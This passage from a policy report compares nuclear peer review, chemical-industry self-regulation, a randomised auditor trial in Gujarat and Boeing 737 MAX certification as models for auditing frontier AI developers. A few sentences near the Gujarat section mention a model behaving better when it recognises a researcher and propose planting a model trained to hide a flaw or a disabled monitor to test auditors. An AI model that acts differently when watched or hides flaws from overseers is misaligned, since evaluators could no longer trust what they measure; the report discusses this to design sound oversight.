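INPO is backed by the NRC, which can revoke a plant's licence. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the operator to report it, and if the operator doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. Trout, citing Rees, mentions a case in which INPO got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." In the two-developer game, this corresponds to peers doing much of the detecting,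 while the insurer and the regulator impose most of the penalty.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

According to INPO, at the end of 2024 the median plant could deliver more than 93 percent of its full output, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates were close to record lows. Unplanned shutdowns had become much rarer over the previous decade, and far fewer plants received poor scores. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island.

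The absence of a second meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. If American reactors still had one every 20 years on average, the chance of going 47 years without any would be e^(−47/20), or nearly 10 percent. Smaller and more frequent failures are therefore a better guide. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. But every operator had joined INPO, so nobody could compare members with similar companies outside it.

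After 1979, operators had reasons to improve apart from INPO's inspections. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements whose members learned to diagnose faults in individual plants, and then to stricter rules and enforcement. According to the National Academies, in the early 1980s the NRC was considering tougher regulation of how utilities managed their plants, just as the industry was organising its own bodies.

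INPO's best evidence comes from its responses to particular problems. When it noticed reactor operators making more mistakes in 2016, it issued mandatory recommendations and made more than 20 special visits over the next two years, and performance improved. But INPO intervenes when results are unusually bad, and a run of bad luck tends to end without intervention, so performance might have improved anyway. Its own report also shows that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO admits that the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level.

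In 1996 the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* concluded that major safety problems had gone unresolved, that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself, and that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do the job. These conclusions are compatible with INPO's successes. Peers can fairly easily persuade a company to run its plant well day to day, because doing so also saves it money. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place. It is harder for peers to persuade a company to buy expensive new equipment, which was important at Fukushima.

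### Peer review abroad, and Fukushima

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It has about 130 members and sends teams from other operators to review members' plants. INPO runs one of its four regional centres. No international regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO's advice, and national security can limit cooperation. INPO says that American export controls have reduced what it shares with WANO in recent years.

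Governments review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994. Each country reports on its own plants and regulator, and the others question it at a meeting in Vienna. The treaty does not provide for inspectors or penalties. The March 2023 review of the United States identified six challenges, four of which began with the word "continuing". Another was to decide when to invite an international team to examine the American regulator.

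Japan took part in both systems when a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in 2011 and three reactors melted down. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* identifies filters for gas vented from an overpressurised reactor containment as equipment that would have helped. European regulators began to require these filters after Three Mile Island, but Japanese and American regulators did not, and the gas that escaped at Fukushima was unfiltered. Neither WANO nor the convention had removed this difference in requirements between countries, although it had been visible for decades.

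American utilities expected to spend an average of $40 million per reactor on upgrades after the accident, compared with estimates of $210 million in France and $640 million in Japan. The American industry considered the filters too expensive. Operators have good reason to press a laggard to meet the common standard, but much less reason to press for a higher one that would be expensive for all of them. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* counts the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the lessons of the accident.

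### Testing the conditions on frontier AI

Brookings' *A Public Role for the Private Sector* (2016) expects more self-regulation where government rules look likely, competition is fairly low, activists apply pressure, companies depend on their reputations, and their assets are hard to put to other uses. American nuclear power in 1979 fitted this description well. The oil industry fitted it less well when a presidential commission looked to INPO as a model after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* found the idea intriguing but pointed out that drilling technology is more varied, that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns, and that companies would worry about their trade secrets. Frontier AI companies have at least the antitrust and trade-secret problems.

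INPO seems to have depended most on a shared reputation, little competition for customers, a regulator able to shut down plants, and a stable technology.

AI developers only partly share a reputation. Electricity from a careless plant is identical to electricity from a careful one, but people know whose chatbot they are using and can switch after an incident. Trout argues that a rare catastrophe would be different because the backlash would hit every developer, as it hit every nuclear operator after Three Mile Island. The Hugging Face breach had some of this effect, since it contributed to calls for the whole industry to slow down. Developers therefore have a common interest in preventing a disaster, but may well profit from one another's smaller failures.

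Competition is a more serious obstacle. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so visiting inspectors learned little that could help their own utility take the host's customers. Some utilities now compete, but INPO's members still share safety information while keeping power market data to themselves. There are so few frontier AI companies that nearly every qualified peer works for a direct rival, and a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI could hardly avoid seeing valuable research. The visitor would also learn how close the rival was to catching up, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model can make a race more dangerous.

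INPO is having trouble recruiting new reactor companies. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that such companies question anything that does not contribute directly to profit and have not yet seen what INPO can do for their reliability. Frontier AI companies resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the utilities of 1979.

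American developers also do not need a licence to release a frontier model, so inspectors from rival companies would have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to. The White House accord, which carries no penalties, does not fill that gap. Even INPO may be losing some of its backing, because the NRC plans to inspect plants less. An NRC staff paper links the changes in part to an executive order to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and Nieh has justified reducing inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. That argument is risky if, as research cited by Trout suggests, self-regulation works partly because of the threat of stricter regulation.

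AI development moves too fast for inspectors to copy INPO's timetable unchanged. A lesson about a faulty pump may hold for decades, but Anthropic produced three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so inspectors who visited every two years would miss most models. They could still examine things that change more slowly, such as how staff respond to alarms and whether managers listen to bad news. INPO's teams spend much of their time on similar questions.

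INPO's inspectors also have records to work from, because its members must report the most urgent events within six business days. Drawing on experience as an AI auditor, August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that most organisations keep no record of near misses. At one university, a chatbot had been opening students' personal files unnecessarily, and the engineers fixed the fault but never logged it. August wants the law to set deadlines for reporting incidents, which would not require developers to trust one another.

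### Proposals for an AI version

Writers who apply domestic nuclear safety rules to AI are mostly optimistic, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They borrow ideas such as incident reporting, liability law, and requiring developers to show that risks are below a set limit. Others look to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an international body.

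Trout offers a detailed plan based on NEIL and INPO. A law would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they would own together. The mutual would become the centre of the industry's self-regulation, with antitrust protection on safety matters, and could pay for shared safety research. Each developer could vote on its board, which would give it some say over what its rivals did. Trout sees the beginnings of such a body in the Frontier Model Forum, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

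A compulsory mutual insurer would keep newcomers from refusing to join, and its premiums would act as a penalty even without a licensing agency. But Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more. Insurers also struggle to price dangers nobody has identified yet. Members who controlled the board might vote against costly precautions, much as American nuclear operators resisted the filters.

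Stein and colleagues prefer that the state do the most sensitive work. In nuclear cybersecurity, one of their nine cases, public bodies collect evidence alongside the operators' own staff, judge the results themselves and audit the auditors. Government inspectors could look at a developer's secrets without working for its competitors. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could take hundreds of public employees, roughly as many as INPO employs.

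## Chemical plants: a voluntary programme and a trial of auditors' pay

Chemical manufacturers allow a better test of self-regulation than nuclear operators, all of whom belong to INPO, because many chemical companies never joined their industry's programme, Responsible Care, and American factories have reported their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat also provides unusually good evidence about outside auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). About half of the 473 plants in the trial could no longer choose or pay their own auditors.

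### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980, and most did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

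*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with many requirements and little enforcement. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

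King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members of the programme. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, so that they could tell a dirty factory from one that was just large.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members did get cleaner, but there was no sign that the programme was the cause.

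It is less certain that the programme itself slowed its members' progress. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and other companies was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. The factories also reported their own emissions, so if members reported more carefully than other companies, they would have looked dirtier by comparison than they were.

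King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to protect their reputations. A company with a poor record gains most from membership because it makes the company look like its more careful competitors, and after an accident the company can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders cannot see what members do. The protection seems to have been valuable. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

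An AI body that admitted any developer willing to sign, and never expelled one, could offer the same cover. This would also be harder to detect, because AI developers have no equivalent of the public emissions register. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Companies choose whether to join, so comparing members with non-members may confuse the programme's effect with the kind of company it attracts. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. For example, strict local rules in New Jersey may make it cheaper for a company to join Responsible Care, but they should not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. An early draft found no average effect on pollution per employee, though some versions of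 the analysis found increases of 7 to 9 percent. The final paper, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The size of the estimated effect seems to depend on the method, but neither the draft nor the final paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66, which would be about a 15 percent reduction from the same starting point. They calculate that even this smaller effect saved $180 million a year.

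Both findings may be right. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its own workers, so a manager has good reason to use the programme's safety advice. Emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so the manager has less reason to reduce them. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary body could do a lot to prevent failures that embarrass them or cost them money, but much less to reduce risks that fall on other people.

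Responsible Care later added outside checks. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings, a defender of the programme replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

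Studies of the years after 2005 are less encouraging. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. One possible explanation is that the programme had already prevented the easily avoidable accidents, but that would not explain the result for pollution.

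The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Vidovic and colleagues (2013), in a draft of the same paper, explain that a company had to show that it had a management system and was making progress, but not that its emissions were below any particular level. The law also came to require more of the programme's original activities, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002, so certifiers were often confirming that companies did what they already had to do.

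The auditors may also have been too lenient. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001 among the markets in which companies choose and pay their own auditors. Leniency cannot be the full explanation, since some studies have found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than others did. But the Gujarat trial shows how badly auditing can fail under this arrangement.

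### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, the plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

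The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

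Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran the same checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

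"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without being suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. The new system greatly reduced such falsification but did not end it.

Different incentives, rather than better auditors, explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. With the same staff and equipment, they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had.

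The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Air pollution hardly changed, and nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure, the oxygen that microbes use up in dirty water, a drop of that size is about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

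A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the overall effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.11. They think those readings were genuine, because the plants had bad records and other samples from them were also far above average.

More surprisingly, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but not enough to comply. They were responding to the regulator, which punished large violations much more severely than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity less than 10 percent of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70 percent of the time for readings above ten times the limit. In the terms of the two-developer game,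 honest audits raised the chance of detection, q, for every plant, but the penalty, F, was large enough to matter only for the worst polluters.

### Why the parts worked together

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that none would have done much alone. An auditor paid more by a central fund could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Repeat checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. And an auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip the measurements.

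The cost estimates support this. Taking and analysing the samples, including travel, cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit. An auditor who did the work and finished in the top half was paid 52,500 rupees and kept 26,500, while one who invented the readings and finished in the bottom quarter kept 35,000. So even with the bonus, cheating earned about 8,500 rupees more per audit in the short run. In the first year, when everyone got the same fee, it earned 26,000 more. Many auditors were honest anyway, presumably because they feared being struck off by the regulator or losing their place in the better-paid scheme.

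The bonus probably helped too. When the bonus began, the pollution readings reported by auditors in the new system jumped, while readings in the old system did not. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers introduced the bonus for all auditors in the new system at the same time.

The regulator kept part of the trial's design. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that it made random assignment of auditors a requirement in 2015, and 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, reports that it also adopted a predetermined fee. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that the new national rules also assign auditors at random. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees and repeat audits.

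### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. If one agency seemed likely to give a poor rating, the bank could hire another. Investors and regulators relied on the ratings, and many securities with top ratings later lost most of their value.

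Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

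The comparison with Gujarat is not exact. A few large rating agencies dominated the market, and their valuable reputations should have made them more careful than dozens of small audit firms competing on price, but they still failed. They also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole United States at once, a common and perhaps honest mistake that payment by a neutral party would not have corrected.

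In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an issuer could no longer withhold payment over a bad rating, but the issuer still chose the agency. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### What AI audits could copy

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy, and a separate body could use it to pay auditors a fixed fee, whatever they found. It is harder to decide who controls the fund, and this question has already caused a dispute over the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

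Random assignment would help too, because a developer could no longer invite only the evaluators it liked. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas only a handful of organisations can audit AI developers. A developer could stay on good terms with all of them, for example by offering their staff jobs or giving them free use of its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs, but in AI that would add to the worry about auditors befriending the developers they audit.

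A repeat check requires something that can be measured twice. OpenAI and SecureBio got similar virology scores for Astra, which suggests that written tests nearly meet this requirement. A second team could also repeat attacks on a model's safeguards, or confirm that a monitoring system was switched on. The developer would have to preserve an exact copy of the model and its filters, since both may change within weeks.

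A bigger problem is that AI audits would produce fewer measurements to check. A Gujarat team that visited 15 plants three times each and measured about eight pollutants would produce about 360 readings a year. Checking a fifth of them would give about 70 comparisons, enough to tell a dishonest auditor from an unlucky one. An auditor of AI companies might write only one or two reports a year. If a second team disagreed with a report, it would be hard to know whether the auditor had been lenient, careless or right.

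Many of the most important findings depend on judgement rather than measurement, such as whether a model could replace a rare weapons specialist or whether managers listen to their safety staff, and two honest experts may disagree about them. Paying auditors to agree with a second team would be harmful here, because it would encourage them to guess what that team will say. It also would not correct errors that both teams share, such as trusting a model that behaves better when it recognises a researcher.

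Planting faults for auditors to find might work better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to do this, because pollution varies on its own. For AI, the body that pays the auditors could arrange with a few people at the company to disable a monitor in a test system, or to supply a model trained to hide a known flaw. It would then know the right answer without measuring anything twice. An auditor who missed the fault might still be honest, but the miss would show that the audit could overlook faults of that kind. This would only work if the rest of the company did not know, and it could not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

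Auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, a kind of penalty the White House accord lacks.

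## Aviation: delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Plants in Gujarat had to hire an outside firm to audit them, whereas American aircraft makers have their own employees do much of the checking on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Other countries largely accept the FAA's approval, so a mistake in certifying an American aircraft can put passengers at risk in countries such as Indonesia.

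### How delegation works

A new aircraft needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. The law lets the FAA delegate work on both. Under its current system, in full operation since 2009, a manufacturer sets up a unit of employees who test parts of the aircraft and decide whether they meet the FAA's rules. During the certification of the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives.

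The FAA has delegated work in some form since the 1920s, according to testimony from the U.S. Department of Transportation, and regulators in other countries do it too. The people who best understand a flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. Delegation also saves money. AviationPros' *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) reports that the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year without it. The FAA also expanded delegation as part of a reorganisation intended to speed up approvals.

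FAA officials told Congress in 2019 that delegation was "not self-certification", because the agency keeps oversight authority and decides how much to delegate (U.S. Department of Transportation testimony). It is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever is new or critical to safety. But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries in which public bodies are most involved in auditing. Both descriptions can be right, because the FAA writes the rules and issues the certificate even when Boeing's staff do most of the certification work.

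### Competition with Airbus and a new piece of software

The House committee's Democratic staff wrote their report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. They trace the MAX to December 2010, when Airbus launched the A320neo and promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning a new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. An industry analyst expected this to cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

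The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing else was wrong.

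Boeing also wanted pilots to move from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to cut the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The FAA was more likely to require the training if MCAS looked new or difficult to handle.

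### What Boeing knew and what the FAA heard

Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds if a system like MCAS activates by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents but never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

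Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016, so that it could move the aircraft's tail surfaces further at low speed. The company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or decided | What reached the FAA |
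|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | At least four authorized representatives knew, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because a "new function" might require more certification work and training | A representative agreed to the plan, apparently without telling the FAA |
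| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful version | Hours later, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020, and Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash |

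On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the controls MCAS was moving. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention the switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died. Two months later, Elwell acknowledged to the committee that MCAS should have been classed as critical to safety.

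### Delegation, commercial pressure and weak oversight

Boeing's representatives noticed the danger and asked some of the right questions, but only inside Boeing. The House committee found that in several cases no rule required them to tell the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, added that layers of company procedure made it hard for representatives to contact the agency directly. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

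Commercial pressure explains why Boeing wanted MCAS to look minor. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room and cut 2,000 hours of testing from the aircraft's electronics to save money. This looks like a race to the bottom, but it would have been a terrible gamble even for a company that cared only about profit. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, which was the profit on more than 1,200 aircraft if each earned the $12 million to $15 million that Moody's, a credit-rating agency, had estimated. The pressure probably did its damage by discouraging people from finding out how large the risk was. If so, making AI developers liable for accidents may do less than one would hope, because a company has to recognise a danger before the prospect of paying for it can change its behaviour.

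The FAA had too few people overseeing Boeing. The review panel counted 24 engineers in the responsible office and about 1,500 authorized representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. The FAA also delegated more of its work as the MAX programme went on, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The panel found that the delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had originally kept for itself.

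More engineers would not have solved every problem, because FAA officials themselves agreed to remove MCAS from the manual and excused Boeing from fitting a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. FAA managers also overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on two other safety questions, about the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The committee calls this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator has come to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. In a later survey, 56 percent of the FAA's certification staff thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

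Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports a more restrained conclusion from the Transportation Department's Inspector General, whose office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in that process led to a significant misunderstanding. This finding is troubling because it means an aircraft model can satisfy the rules and still crash twice in five months. Defenders of delegation can point to a strong record, since American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when delegation was already extensive. That record shows that delegation usually works for familiar technology, but MCAS was a new system on a new model.

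### One certificate, many countries

In aviation, mutual recognition usually allows a limited review by the accepting authority, but it still saves much work. The MAX already had customers around the world when the FAA certified it in March 2017, and a Malaysian airline was flying passengers in it two months later. Few countries could have assembled enough engineers to examine the whole design themselves, and those that could would mostly have repeated the same tests.

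It also meant that the FAA's mistake applied almost everywhere, as an error in a shared AI standard would. Both aircraft that crashed belonged to non-US airlines.

China, the European Union and Canada were among the authorities that grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March, three days after the second crash. They could act without understanding MCAS because they knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months. Although they had recognised the American certificate, they could still ban the aircraft from their airspace. These independent regulators limited the damage from the FAA's error, but they had not caught it in advance and acted only after the second crash.

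Foreign regulators were also less willing to rely on the FAA afterwards. In September 2020, Good Morning America reported, authorities and flight crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review Boeing's proposed pilot training. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly in November 2020, while the Canadian and European authorities did their own reviews and waited until January 2021 to clear it.

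The lesson for common AI rules is that a country accepting another's certificate should keep the power to suspend it and enough experts to know when to do so. A second authority could save effort by examining only what is new in a design, but this would have worked for the MAX only if Boeing had described MCAS as new, which its staff had planned to avoid.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority since

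Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots actually respond. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the MAX 10 was approved in October 2026 after nearly 1,000 test flights and was the first commercial aircraft to meet all of the law's requirements. It has an improved system for measuring the angle of attack. Airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to equip the MAX aircraft they already fly with protection against false readings.

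The FAA has taken back some of the certification work it had delegated. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other new or critical features.

Boeing has regained its authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The FAA had stopped the company from issuing them for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the agency. It had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) restored the authority for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, because inspections had found similar quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when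 the FAA did. This was a sensible test, although Boeing, unlike the auditors under Gujarat's old system, knew when inspectors would be comparing its work. Airways points out that the decision does not let Boeing certify its own designs.

The FAA's oversight of Boeing has remained weak. In early 2021, the Inspector General found that the agency still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approve designs. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, describes a further audit that found weaknesses in how the agency monitored production. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, the FAA capped the number of MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, a penalty that even a very large company will notice. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports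 that the agency raised the cap in October 2025.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company would be in a similar position to Boeing's representatives, since they would learn a lot from the staff and rely on them for information. They would be more independent in that another organisation would employ them, but they would have less power behind them. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas Anthropic could still release a model after evaluators working there had published a criticism of it.

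The MAX case suggests that evaluators need a duty to report serious concerns outside the company and a direct way to do so. A right to publish is not enough if evaluators can feel that telling a colleague is sufficient. They should also reassess a system whenever the developer makes it more powerful, which nobody did when Boeing strengthened MCAS in 2016. AI developers change their models and filters far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, and a company that faces a full evaluation for each new model has an incentive to avoid it by calling the next model an update.

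The people who check aircraft safety have advantages that AI evaluators lack. They work from detailed rules, and those for large aircraft have changed more than 130 times since 1964. A test pilot who takes ten seconds to respond has plainly missed a four-second limit, but OpenAI says most of its pass marks for the most dangerous biological abilities are preliminary. Government investigators examine air crashes whether or not the manufacturer invites them, and Indonesia published its final report on the Lion Air crash within a year. By contrast, METR's investigators could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. American airlines make more than ten million flights a year, so regulators have decades of data that help them spot an unusual run of accidents. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of one model within days, but they cannot recall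 an AI model that people have already downloaded.

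## Banking and shipping: common rules against competition between countries

Aviation authorities accept one another's certificates mainly to save work, but bank supervisors and port authorities agreed on common rules because they feared that laxer countries would take their banks' business or send unsafe ships to their coasts. Their experience bears on the sixth step of the race-to-the-bottom argument, which holds that a strict rule in one country moves the problem to another.

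### Why bank supervisors agreed on a minimum

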